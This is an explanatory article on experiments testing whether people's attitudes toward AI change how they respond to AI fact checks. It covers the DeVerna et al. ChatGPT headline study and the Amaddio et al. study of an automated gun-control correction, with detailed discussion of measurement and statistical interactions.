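# Attitudes toward AI and how people respond to AI fact checks and recommendations

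## How attitudes toward AI are measured and how their effects are tested

An AI fact check is a verdict on a claim, with or without reasons, that an AI system produces or is said to have produced. Much of the interest in these verdicts comes from their speed, since a professional fact-checker can need hours or days for a single claim, according to Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*. An attitude toward AI is a person's overall view of the technology, favourable or unfavourable. Researchers have used online experiments to test whether that attitude changes how people respond to an AI's verdict.

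Suppose Ana likes AI and Ben finds it sinister, and both see the same headline with a chatbot's note that it is probably false. Most people would guess that the note changes Ana's mind more than Ben's. If they are right, Ana benefits more than Ben when the note is correct, but is also more likely to be misled when it is wrong.

### The survey experiment and discernment

Researchers typically recruit several hundred or a few thousand people online, show them all the same headlines, and randomly assign some of them to also see an AI verdict with each headline. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics, education and liking for AI, so any later difference in their answers is, apart from chance, the effect of the verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used this design to test ChatGPT's verdicts on political news in *Fact-checking information from large language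 models can decrease headline discernment*. Other researchers give everyone the same correction and vary only the source label, a statement that a message comes from an AI or from a human. They estimate the effect of the label, which can be zero even when the correction works well.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines a person believes (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones. They used this measure because a fact check that made people doubt everything would lower belief in false headlines without helping anyone tell them from true ones. Suppose people see 20 true and 20 false headlines. People in the control group, who see no fact checks, believe on average 14 of the true ones (70%) and 6 of the false ones (30%), so their discernment is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. If people who see fact checks believe 16 true headlines and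 4 false ones, their discernment is 80 − 20 = 60 points. If they instead believe 10 true headlines and 2 false ones, their discernment is 50 − 10 = 40 points, so they are more suspicious than the control group but, by this measure, no better at telling true from false.

Measuring discernment alone can miss differences in deference, which is how far a person's answer moves toward the AI's, whether the AI is right or wrong. If Ana defers more than Ben, she gains more discernment from an accurate AI and loses more from an inaccurate one. When the AI is right about some headlines and wrong about others, her gains and losses can cancel out. An experiment may therefore find no link between attitude and discernment even if people who like AI follow it more closely. To detect this difference in deference, researchers have to analyze the headlines the AI got right separately from the ones it got wrong.

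### The questionnaires

*Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Sindermann, Sha and colleagues, 2021) introduced the shorter of the two main questionnaires, the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI). People rate their agreement with five statements from 0 to 10: that they fear AI, that they trust it, that it will destroy humankind, that it will benefit humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. Among participants from Germany, China and the UK, most of them students, answers on trust and benefit clustered as "acceptance" and the other three as "fear", though the job-loss item fitted the fear cluster poorly. DeVerna and colleagues dropped that item, used a seven-point scale, reversed the scores on the two remaining fear items and averaged all four answers into one score.

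*Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2020) introduced a longer instrument, the GAAIS. Respondents rate 20 statements on a five-point scale. Twelve are positive statements about usefulness and excitement ("I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do"), and eight are negative statements about worries such as spying, unethical use and loss of control. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) presents a ten-item version that keeps the positive and negative subscales.

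Some experimenters measure trust in AI, the narrower expectation that AI is reliable and useful. Amaddio and colleagues had people rate AI on three scales between opposite adjectives, covering how beneficial, useful and trustworthy it is. Such a measure takes a few seconds, but it leaves out fear, so a person who thinks AI is both useful and dangerous scores high.

Averaging fear and trust into one score also loses information. Someone who strongly agrees with all four statements in the shortened ATAI says that she trusts AI, expects it to benefit humankind, fears it and expects it to destroy humankind. Some people do answer this way. After the two negative items are reversed, her answers are 7, 7, 1 and 1, which average 4. Someone with no opinion who picks the midpoint every time also gets 4. A statistical model that uses this average therefore can't distinguish strong mixed feelings from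 no opinion.

The evidence favours measuring positive and negative attitudes toward AI separately. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) gave the questionnaire to 304 British adults and found that the positive and negative factors correlated at only 0.40, so each accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. A model with two factors also fitted the answers much better than a model with one, and they advise against calculating an overall mean. Fear and acceptance also differ in what they predict. In a small survey of 82 people in China, Sindermann and colleagues found that willingness to use a self-driving car correlated at 0.52 with acceptance but at −0.04 with fear, so averaging the two would have weakened the correlation.

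Studies score the GAAIS differently. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, an experiment on judging faces, scored the two subscales separately. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation* added all 20 items into a total between 20 and 100, which gives usefulness more weight than worry because the scale has more positive items than negative ones.

I expect readers of fact checks to care most about how often the AI gets its facts right, which these questionnaires barely cover.

 

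Only one GAAIS item concerns errors ("I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors"), and of the eight negative items, it was the most weakly related to the negative subscale in the British sample. A person may fear AI's effects on society and still think it can judge well whether a senator said something.

### Three findings that look alike

To test whether attitude changes the effect of a fact check, researchers fit a model with four terms:

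y = b0 + b1(treatment) + b2(attitude) + b3(treatment × attitude)

Here y is the outcome, such as the percentage of true headlines a person believes. Treatment is 1 for people who saw the fact checks and 0 for everyone else. For simplicity, attitude is 1 for people who like AI, such as Ana, and 0 for people who do not, such as Ben. Then b0 is belief among people like Ben who saw no fact checks, b1 is the effect of the fact checks on people like Ben, and b2 is the difference in belief between people like Ana and people like Ben when neither group sees fact checks. The interaction coefficient, b3, is how much larger the effect of the fact checks is for people like Ana than for people like Ben. If b3 differs from zero, attitude is a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of a treatment's effect.

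The table shows two invented results for true headlines that the AI correctly called true.

| | Ben, no fact check | Ben, fact check | Ana, no fact check | Ana, fact check | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana believes more throughout | 50% | 60% | 58% | 68% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| The fact check moves Ana more | 50% | 55% | 50% | 65% | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In the upper row, people who like AI are more inclined to believe headlines with or without fact checks, and the fact checks add 10 points for everyone. In the lower row, the two groups start at the same level, and the fact checks add 5 points for Ben and 15 for Ana. If we had only the columns with fact checks, we would see Ana ahead of Ben by 8 points in the upper row and 10 in the lower, and we could not tell which row shows moderation. A study without a control group has this problem because it can estimate only the sum of b2 and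 b3.

Ana may also rate the AI as more reliable than Ben does, say 6 out of 7 against his 3. This rating is a different outcome from belief, and it is compatible with either row. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish between judging a system trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and acting on its output, which people often conflate in everyday talk. They cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. A reliability rating is therefore poor evidence about b3.

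Two of the model's coefficients are easy to misread in published tables. The sign of b3 depends on the outcome. If y is belief in false headlines that the AI called false, a stronger effect on Ana makes b3 negative. The coefficient b1 is the effect for someone whose attitude score is zero. Nobody can score zero on a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 7, so researchers usually first subtract the average score from everyone's score, which makes b1 the effect for a person of average attitude.

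### What attitude may stand in for

Researchers randomly assign who sees the fact checks, but they do not assign attitudes toward AI, which vary with other characteristics. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI* (2026) reports an Australian survey in which men, people with a university degree and people who had used AI held more favourable views on both the ATAI and the GAAIS. Contrary to the stereotype, adults over 60 were less fearful or negative than younger adults. Schepman and Rodway found that people who distrusted corporations tended to have more negative attitudes toward AI, and people who trusted others in general tended to view its benefits more positively.

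If the fact checks move Ana more than Ben, the reason may be her schooling or her habit of trusting whatever she reads, rather than her attitude toward AI. That difference may still be all a platform needs to predict which users its errors will mislead, but making Ben like AI would not necessarily make him respond as Ana does. Adding age and education to the model as control variables adjusts only for differences in the level of belief. The model also needs to include treatment multiplied by age and treatment multiplied by education, so that it can separate their influence on the treatment effect from that of attitude. Comparing AI fact checks with human ones also helps. If people who like AI respond more strongly to both, the explanation is probably broader than their view of AI.

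### Asking about AI after the task

The timing of the questionnaire matters because a fact check can change what people think of AI. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their estimates by controlling for, or selecting on, variables that the treatment could have affected. Researchers do this when they sort people by an attitude reported after the task.

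Suppose researchers show the fact checks to 100 people who like AI and 100 who do not, and show none to equal numbers of each. Everyone starts from the same level of belief, and the fact checks raise it by 10 points on average in both groups, so the true interaction is zero. Among those who like AI, 60 find the verdicts convincing and move 15 points, while 40 find them poor and move only 2.5. The poor verdicts also turn those 40 against AI, so researchers who measure attitudes only after the fact checks will count them as unfavourable. The treated "favourable" group then consists of the 60 convinced people, with an effect of 15 points. The treated "unfavourable" group grows to 140, with an average effect of just under 8. The analysis therefore shows an interaction of about 7 points, which results from measuring attitudes after the fact checks instead of before.

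Asking beforehand avoids this, but questions about fearing or trusting AI may put people on their guard before they read the verdicts. Sindermann and colleagues tested whether material about AI shown before the ATAI would change people's answers. Their main Chinese survey opened with a short introduction to AI and questions about AI products. The control survey of 82 people left out the introduction and did not mention that the products used AI. Scores did not differ significantly. This is somewhat reassuring about the questionnaire's stability, but 82 people are too few to rule out a modest shift, and reading a general introduction is a milder experience than watching an AI get headlines wrong.

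### Why interactions need large samples

Interactions are much harder to estimate than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) derives the figure of 16 from a mathematical step and an assumption about the world.

Take N = 400 people, half of whom like AI, and show the fact checks to half of each camp. Let individual answers vary around their group's average with a standard deviation (σ) of 20 points. The average effect is the difference between two groups of 200. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is

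√(σ²/200 + σ²/200) = 2σ/√N = 2 points.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, the effect on people who like AI minus the effect on people who do not. It involves four groups of 100, and the noise from all four adds up:

√(σ²/100 + σ²/100 + σ²/100 + σ²/100) = 4σ/√N = 4 points.

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect and is assumed to be half as large. Suppose fact checks add 7.0 points for people who like AI and 4.2 for everyone else. The average effect is then 5.6 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the groups, is 2.8 points. The average effect is 2.8 times its standard error, but the interaction is only 0.7 times its own, a ratio one quarter as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people,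 or 6,400 instead of 400.

With 400 people, the researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect and, by Gelman's calculation, a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If they do detect the interaction, their estimate will be misleading, because only an overestimate can reach statistical significance in so small a sample. Such estimates average more than three times the true value, or between 9 and 10 points when the true interaction is 2.8. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* also shows that the required sample grows steeply as the interaction gets smaller. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

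Small samples also make it easy to wrongly conclude that an interaction exists because the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. The research-methods blog Data Colada describes this mistake as very common. In the example, each camp's effect has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so an effect of 7.0 is significant and one of 4.2 is not. The difference between the camps is 2.8 points with a standard error of 4, which is no evidence that the effects differ. An author who compared only the significance of the two effects could wrongly conclude that the fact checks worked only on people who like AI.

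Short questionnaires measure attitudes with more random error, which tends to shrink the estimated interaction. In the control survey by Sindermann and colleagues, the two acceptance items had an internal consistency of 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement between items.

The factor of 16 is a default and falls quickly when attitudes matter more. In Gelman's other examples, effects of 30 in one group and 10 in the other require 4 times the sample, and effects of 40 and 0 require no increase. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* makes the related point that the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape. An experiment just large enough to detect the average effect of a fact check would therefore have a good chance of detecting the difference if people who dislike AI ignored the fact check entirely. It would probably miss a difference like the one between 7.0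 and 4.2 points. With 400 people, an estimated interaction of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +8 points, which extends further from zero in each direction than the average effect.

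## ChatGPT fact checks of political headlines

In December 2024, DeVerna and colleagues published an experiment on ChatGPT's fact checks in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked 2,159 US adults about their attitudes toward AI, then randomly assigned some of them to see ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines, so the results can show whether people with different attitudes respond differently. On average, the verdicts did not improve discernment between true and false headlines, and attitude made no detectable difference to this result. Attitude does seem to matter in some narrower comparisons, mostly among people who chose to read the fact checks. Press accounts reported that people favourable to AI believed and shared more headlines after reading the fact checks, but the data don't support a claim that strong.

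### Forced and optional fact checks

All participants saw the same 40 real headlines about US politics. Twenty were true and 20 false, and half of each set favoured Democrats and half Republicans. The false ones came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and many had started as satire ("Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers"). The true ones came from outlets such as the New York Times and Fox News and dated from August and September 2022.

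The researchers asked 1,049 people whether they believed each headline and the other 1,110 whether they would consider sharing it online. They kept the two questions apart because thinking about whether a headline is true can change a person's willingness to share it. Participants could answer only yes or no.

Each of these groups had four conditions of 241 to 311 people. Control participants saw only the headlines. In the forced condition, ChatGPT's fact check appeared under every headline. In the optional condition, people saw it only if they asked for it. In the human condition, they saw fact checks written by DeVerna. People in the forced and optional conditions knew their fact checks came from ChatGPT, while those in the human condition learned only that they would see fact-checking information.

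The difference between the forced and control conditions estimates the effect of seeing ChatGPT's fact checks. In the optional condition, participants were randomly assigned to be offered the fact checks but chose whether to view them. Comparing everyone in that condition with the control group therefore estimates the effect of the offer. Most of the attitude findings that drew attention come from comparing two self-selected groups, the people who accepted the offer and those who did not.

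Participants answered the four ATAI items before they saw any headlines, and those in the two ChatGPT conditions answered them again at the end. Scores run from 1 to 7, with higher scores being more favourable. The control group answered only once, so comparisons with the other conditions have to use the first set of answers. This avoids the distortion that comes from measuring attitudes after the treatment. After the first ATAI, participants read a short introduction to ChatGPT, which warned that it might not always be accurate. That warning may have narrowed the gap between people like Ana and people like Ben before the first headline appeared.

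### What ChatGPT got right and wrong

On 25 January 2023, the researchers entered each headline into the public ChatGPT website, which ran a GPT-3.5 model at the time, and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. They used the first answer. Three researchers independently classified each answer as "true", "false" or "unsure", and the majority vote determined the final label.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
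|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT did much better on the false headlines than on the true ones, probably because many of the false ones were older and several were absurd enough to reject without any knowledge of the news. Its knowledge ended in 2021, before any of the true stories appeared. DeVerna and colleagues call a model's inability to confirm events that happened after its training the "breaking news problem."

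All four true headlines that ChatGPT called false concerned Donald Trump. One reported that a company was asking its shareholders to delay a merger with Trump's media firm, and ChatGPT replied that Trump was not involved in any media company. The other errors were less clear-cut. For the headline about Trump's pledge to pardon some of the Capitol rioters, ChatGPT wrote that he had made no recent public statement about pardons as of 2021, and it advised checking credible sources. The coders classed this answer as "false", but they classed a similar one, in which ChatGPT said it was not aware of any ruling that Senator Lindsey Graham must testify, as "unsure". The coders agreed fairly well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but a wrong verdict can be hard to tell from an admission of ignorance, and every result about wrong verdicts is based on these four headlines.

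### Average effects

The table shows how far each condition's discernment differed from the control group's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, forced | −4.5 (−10.0 to 0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
| ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 (−5.5 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to 2.9) |
| Human | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) | +9.0 (4.9 to 13.3) |

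The experiment can't show that people trust human fact-checkers and discount ChatGPT, because the human fact checks were always correct, while ChatGPT gave the correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. Each human fact check also opened by stating that the claim was true or false, and those for true headlines added that the publisher was trustworthy. People who responded to both sources in the same way would still have gained far more from the human fact checks.

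The researchers added the human condition after reviewers asked for it. They collected its data between March and June 2024, without a new control group, whereas they had run the other conditions in March 2023. Participants in the human condition had therefore had another year to hear about events such as Trump's promised pardons. Most of the gain came from true headlines, which these participants believed 15.6 points more often than the control group did. Later news, rather than the fact checks, could explain some of that increase. The sharing group has a further problem, because the proportion of people lost from the sample differed significantly between its human and control conditions.

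The near-zero averages for ChatGPT combine increases and decreases. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared the forced and control conditions by type of verdict. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, with a confidence interval from 6.9 to 18.7. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. One of these claimed that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican". ChatGPT answered that a person with racist views might well want this, which a reader could easily take as partial confirmation. In the sharing group, people became 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT called true and 9.8 points more willing to share the two uncertain false ones.

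ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts had no detectable benefit. In a regression adjusting for age and education, belief in those headlines was 2.9 points higher in the forced condition than in the control condition, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants therefore deferred to ChatGPT when it wrongly rejected true news but not when it correctly rejected false news. People who believe a headline as implausible as one about a president suing the Founding Fathers may be hard to persuade with a chatbot's fact check, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

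### Attitude and the effect on discernment

To test whether attitude changed the effect on discernment, DeVerna and colleagues used a three-way interaction between condition, whether the headline was true, and ATAI score. The coefficient is the change in that effect for each additional ATAI point. In the belief group, it was −0.017 (−1.7 percentage points) for the forced condition (P = 0.415) and −0.026 for the optional condition (P = 0.159). The P value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if attitude made no difference. For sharing, the coefficients were 0.003 in the forced condition and −0.021 in the optional condition, and neither was significant.

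None of these results suggests that people who like AI benefit more from its fact checks. The forced coefficient for belief has a standard error of 2.0 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.6 to +2.2 points. If Ana scores 5 on the ATAI and Ben scores 3, the data are compatible with the fact checks' effect on discernment being anywhere from 11 points lower for Ana than for Ben to 4 points higher. A large advantage for Ana is therefore unlikely, but a sizeable disadvantage is still possible.

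The experiment was not designed for estimates of this kind. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 44 people per condition and aimed for 250, a comfortable margin for average effects. If an interaction is half the size of the main effect, as Gelman assumes by default, detecting it would take about 700 people per condition. The researchers preregistered analyses of attitude but did not predict their direction.

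Discernment can also hide differences in deference. The separate analyses by verdict are more informative, and one of them hints that people who like AI deferred more. For true headlines that ChatGPT called false, the forced condition's effect on belief became more negative by 3.8 points with each ATAI point. The regression coefficients give this prediction:

effect on belief = 4.2 − 3.8 × ATAI score

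The predicted fall in belief is about 3 points for someone who scores 2, 11 points for someone who scores 4 and 19 points for someone who scores 6. If that pattern is real, it is a worrying kind of over-reliance, because the wrong verdicts misled people who liked AI while barely affecting those who disliked it.

The statistical support for it is weak. The estimate, −3.8 points, has an uncorrected P value of about 0.02, but the researchers ran the same test for five kinds of headline and verdict, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. They used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests, and got 0.104. Another version of the same table corrects for 45 comparisons instead of five and gives 0.934 for the same estimate.

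The other verdicts give no reason to think that people with more favourable attitudes toward AI deferred to ChatGPT more in general. If they did, a correct "false" verdict should have lowered their belief in a false headline more than it lowered other people's. Instead, the effect on belief became 1.0 point more positive with each ATAI point, with a standard error of 0.8. This estimate is based on 18 headlines and is about twice as precise as the one from the four wrong verdicts. For true headlines that ChatGPT called true, the effect rose by 1.3 points per ATAI point, which is the expected direction, but the standard error was 1.9. It would be strange if favourable people deferred more only when ChatGPT was wrong, and four headlines about one politician are not enough to establish that they did.

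### People who chose to read the fact checks

In the optional condition, participants opened the fact checks for slightly more than half of the headlines on average, but few were close to that average. About half opened nearly all of them (an average of 36.7 out of 40), and the rest opened an average of 7.5.

People who opened a fact check were 29 points more likely than those who did not to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false, and between 29 and 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind. Everyone in the forced condition saw the same debunkings, and belief in those headlines was only about 3 points above the control group's. Nearly all of the 29-point gap must therefore come from differences in who opened the fact checks, and for which headlines, rather than from reading them.

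DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have formed an opinion first and then opened the fact check to confirm it or to see whether the AI was wrong. The format may also have contributed, because participants answered yes or no to an offer of help from ChatGPT and then yes or no to the headline. Anyone in the habit of clicking "yes" would both open the fact check and claim to believe the headline. The attention check would not have caught these people, because the researchers told participants to answer "yes" to an invented headline stating that the sky is yellow and excluded everyone who answered "no". This would also have excluded attentive people who forgot the instruction and answered honestly. Habitual yes-clicking can't explain everything, since people who opened the fact check on a true headline that ChatGPT called false were 17 points less likely to believe it.

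The best-known result about attitudes comes from this self-selected comparison. The table shows the change in willingness to share, in percentage points, associated with each additional ATAI point.

| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Fact check opened | Not opened | Difference | Corrected P for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.693 |
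| True, unsure | 13 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.005 |
| True, called false | 4 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.000 |
| False, called false | 18 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.051 |
| False, unsure | 2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.387 |

When people had opened the fact check, each additional point on the ATAI was associated with about 4 to 6 points more willingness to share, regardless of the headline or verdict. Attitude made almost no difference when they had not opened it. The researchers describe this as clear evidence that people with favourable attitudes toward AI who read the fact checks were more likely to share.

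People chose which fact checks to open, so this result doesn't show that reading them made favourable people share more. Ana may open fact checks on stories that interest her and that she already wants to share, while Ben may open them on stories he finds suspicious. Their sharing would then differ among the opened headlines even if the fact checks influenced neither of them. The slopes fit this explanation better than they fit deference. If favourable people shared more because they believed ChatGPT, the slope should be positive for headlines it called true and negative for headlines it called false, but it was about 4 points in both cases.

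Any claim that opening the fact check mattered also has to be based on the differences between the two slopes. After correction, only one of the five differences is significant, the one for true headlines on which ChatGPT gave an unsure verdict. The number of headlines is a major reason for this. The estimated difference is larger (5.9 points) for false headlines with an unsure verdict, but there were only two of them.

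Even the surviving difference may be significant only because of how the test handles repeated answers. The 263 people in this condition each rated 40 headlines but have only one attitude score, so they provide only 263 observations of attitude. A regression can allow for this by "clustering" its standard errors, which means treating one person's answers as related. In the clustered regression, the slope for opened fact checks on false headlines called false is 3.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is not significant (P = 0.156). The follow-up test behind the table gives the same slope a standard error of 0.7 and a P value below 0.001. That test evidently counts every answer as independent, because its 10,498 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much independent information it assumes) equal 263 people times 40 headlines, minus the model's 22 coefficients.

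Clustering also increases the standard errors of the differences. For false headlines that ChatGPT called false, the standard error rises from 1.1 to 3.0 points. If it rose by a similar factor for true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, the 4.4-point difference would no longer be significant. The 3.8-point estimate for wrong verdicts in the forced condition came from the same kind of follow-up test, so its corrected P value of 0.104 is probably too low as well.

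### The effect of offering a fact check

A better test of whether attitude matters in the optional condition compares everyone in it with the control group, whether or not they opened a fact check. Random assignment protects this comparison from selection bias, and the standard errors are clustered. In the sharing group, the interaction between the optional condition and ATAI was 0.059 (standard error 0.026, P = 0.025). The offer of ChatGPT's help therefore raised willingness to share false headlines by 5.9 points more for each additional ATAI point.

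The offer's predicted effect can be positive or negative, depending on attitude. The coefficient for the optional condition itself, which is the predicted effect at an ATAI score of zero, was −0.268, so for false headlines

effect on sharing = −26.8 + 5.9 × ATAI score

The effect is zero at a score of 26.8 / 5.9, or about 4.5. For Ben, with a score of 3, the offer lowers willingness to share false headlines by about 9 points. For someone with a score of 6, the offer raises it by about 9 points. The pattern is similar for true headlines, where the modeled effect is −18.1 + 3.8 × ATAI score and changes sign at about 4.8. The effect on sharing was thus more positive among people who liked AI more, for both true and false headlines. Liking AI had little to do with telling true from false, which is why the interaction with discernment was not significant.

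The offer's average effect on sharing false headlines was close to zero. If an effect that averages zero rises with attitude, it has to cross zero somewhere near the average attitude, so 4.5 is not a special threshold in how people respond.

This is the experiment's best evidence that attitude moderates anything, but it should be treated with some caution. The P value is uncorrected. Together, the two models of discernment contain eight interactions that involve both ATAI and a ChatGPT condition. If attitude made no difference, eight independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about a third of the time. There was also no sign of the same interaction in the forced condition (−0.9 points, P = 0.727), or in the belief group's optional condition (1.3 points, P = 0.527). If ChatGPT's text made people with favourable attitudes share more, the effect should also appear in the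 forced condition, where everyone saw the text.

In the optional condition as a whole, willingness to share false headlines rose by about 5.4 points per ATAI point, more than among opened headlines (4.1 points) or unopened ones (0.9 points). This is probably because favourable people opened more of the fact checks, and opening went with sharing. Perhaps a button offering a ChatGPT fact check draws people like Ana into engaging with a story and puts people like Ben off, but the effect needs to be replicated first because it appeared in only one of two outcomes and one of two conditions.

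### How the press reported the attitude results

Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, wrote that people who like AI were "more likely to believe and share content after seeing the fact-checks." The claim about sharing matches the pattern among people who opened the fact checks, although "after seeing" could be read as causal. The claim about belief does not match, because in the same group belief changed by between −1.1 and +0.8 points per ATAI point, depending on the headline and verdict, and none of these slopes was significant. Dolan also reports the 18-point gain from human fact checks as a rise in belief in true headlines, but it was the gain in discernment.

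Indiana Public Media's *Think you're immune to the influence of Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious. It limits the claim to true headlines for which ChatGPT's fact check was inconclusive, saying that people favourable to AI were more likely to believe and share them. This follows the paper's wording, and the supplement does report a significant interaction for these headlines. The change in belief per ATAI point differed by 3.2 points between people who opened the fact checks and people who did not (corrected P = 0.037). But among people who opened them, the change was only −0.1 points, so those more favourable to AI were no more likely to believe the headlines. The difference arises because belief fell by 3.3 points with each ATAI point among people who did not open the fact checks.

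A verdict can't influence someone who hasn't read it, so that fall must come from selection or chance. Suppose Ana opens the fact check on any story that seems plausible and skips only those she has already dismissed, while Ben never opens one. Ana's unopened headlines would all be ones she disbelieves, while Ben's would include some he believes. Her belief in unopened headlines would be lower than his, even though ChatGPT had changed neither of their minds.

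The instructions in both ChatGPT conditions named ChatGPT as the source of the fact checks, although Indiana Public Media also reports that participants never knew whether a human or ChatGPT had produced them. If that were true, attitude toward AI could hardly have affected how anyone read the fact checks. Only the human condition left the source unstated, and the researchers excluded it from the attitude analyses because they saw no reason for views of AI to affect responses to human fact checks. Including it would have helped to separate attitude toward AI from a general readiness to accept corrections. The attitude models also contain no interactions between condition and age or education.

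### An early version of ChatGPT

Participants took part in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, when many of them probably had little experience with it. They saw a single fixed answer and could not ask follow-up questions. DeVerna told Dolan that the model was already outdated by the time the results appeared. DeVerna has since co-authored a study of newer chatbots. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, those chatbots still had trouble verifying political claims.

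ChatGPT did less harm in this experiment because it could express uncertainty. In 2024 the researchers retested GPT-3.5 on the same headlines and allowed it to answer only "true" or "false". It called 13 of the 20 true headlines false, compared with four under the original prompt. A platform that required true-or-false answers from that model would have put far more true headlines at risk of the 12.75-point fall in belief.

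The forced-choice version also labeled two false headlines as true, but no participant saw this error. An AI that labels a false story as true could do more harm than one that casts doubt on a real story. People who like AI may be the most at risk, but we can't tell from this experiment.

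## An automated correction about gun control

DeVerna and colleagues found little sign that attitude toward AI changes the effect of ChatGPT's verdicts on belief. Amaddio and colleagues looked for a similar difference with a single correction about guns, a subject on which many Americans have firm views. In their two studies, published in February 2026 with data from 2023, everyone read the same false claim and the same correction, attributed to an automated fact checker. People who trusted AI rated the fact checker as more reliable, but overall they were no less likely to keep believing the claim. In the larger study, trust in AI did affect how closely people's beliefs followed their politics. Amaddio and colleagues suggest that people use distrust of AI to dismiss corrections they dislike, but their data only partly support that explanation.

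### The claim and the measures

Participants read a series of statements about Kentucky, one of which claimed that a drop in gun ownership had given the state its lowest violent crime rate in 50 years. According to the correction, gun ownership had not changed during the period and so could not explain the fall in crime. Participants also read that a non-partisan group had funded the system.

Before this, they rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 on the brief three-item measure. One item is about how useful AI is for fact checking, so the score reflects what a person expects of an AI verdict more closely than the ATAI score does.

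The researchers also measured stance, a person's prior position on the issue. They averaged people's support for stricter gun laws with their place on a scale from conservative to liberal, so a high score means a person is liberal and favours gun control. The false claim fit the views of people with high scores. After the correction, participants rated their belief in the claim from −3 (complete rejection) to 3.

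### Expected accuracy and continued belief

In Study 1, 302 people estimated the fact checker's accuracy after reading the claim but before seeing the correction. The average estimate was 70%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points and a range from 0% to 100%. Estimates were 6.1 percentage points higher for each additional point of trust in AI. After the correction, people who trusted AI more also suspected the system less of bias and rated it as more reliable, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale for each point of trust.

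Stance significantly predicted belief in the claim, but trust did not. Each additional point on the stance scale was associated with 0.29 points more belief, so two people four points apart on stance would differ by about 1.2 points on the belief scale after reading the same correction.

Without a control group, neither result shows how much the correction changed anyone's mind. People who trust AI may have believed the claim more readily to begin with. Supporters of gun control probably believed it more readily too, so the stance result doesn't prove that they resisted the correction.

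*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) provides better evidence of resistance. It compares people's trust in headlines before and after a large language model fact-checks them. In one of its two studies, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline fitted the reader's politics.

### Telling people how accurate the system is

In Study 2, Amaddio and colleagues randomly assigned 1,072 people to hear that the system was 67% accurate or that it was 97% accurate. Participants learned this only after reading the correction. The lower figure was close to a 2021 estimate for the best automated systems, and the researchers made up the higher one. The article presents Study 2 as a follow-up to Study 1, but the researchers ran Study 2 first, between June and August 2023, and Study 1 that November.

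The higher figure reduced belief in the claim by 0.51 points on average, and the reduction depended on stance. Each point of stance went with 0.43 points more belief among people told 67%, but only 0.28 points more among those told 97%. The difference between these slopes is the interaction, 0.15 (P = 0.018). It gives the approximate effect of the higher figure at any stance:

effect on belief = −0.51 − 0.15 × (stance − average stance)

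Hearing an accuracy figure of 97% instead of 67% lowered belief in the claim by about 0.8 points for a supporter of gun control two points above the average stance, and by about 0.2 points for an opponent two points below it. The figure therefore had the most effect on people whose politics favoured the claim. Opponents mostly rejected the claim already, so their belief had less room to fall.

This is the best-supported result in the article because the researchers randomly assigned the accuracy figure. However, the P value may be somewhat too low because the final sample includes two pilot batches that the researchers examined before deciding to collect more data.

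People did not simply accept the stated accuracy figures. They rated the "97% accurate" system at 4.99 out of 7 for reliability and the "67% accurate" one at 4.53, a difference of 0.46 points. A one-point difference in trust in AI was associated with a larger difference in rated reliability, 0.57 points. Amaddio and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have believed the 97% figure.

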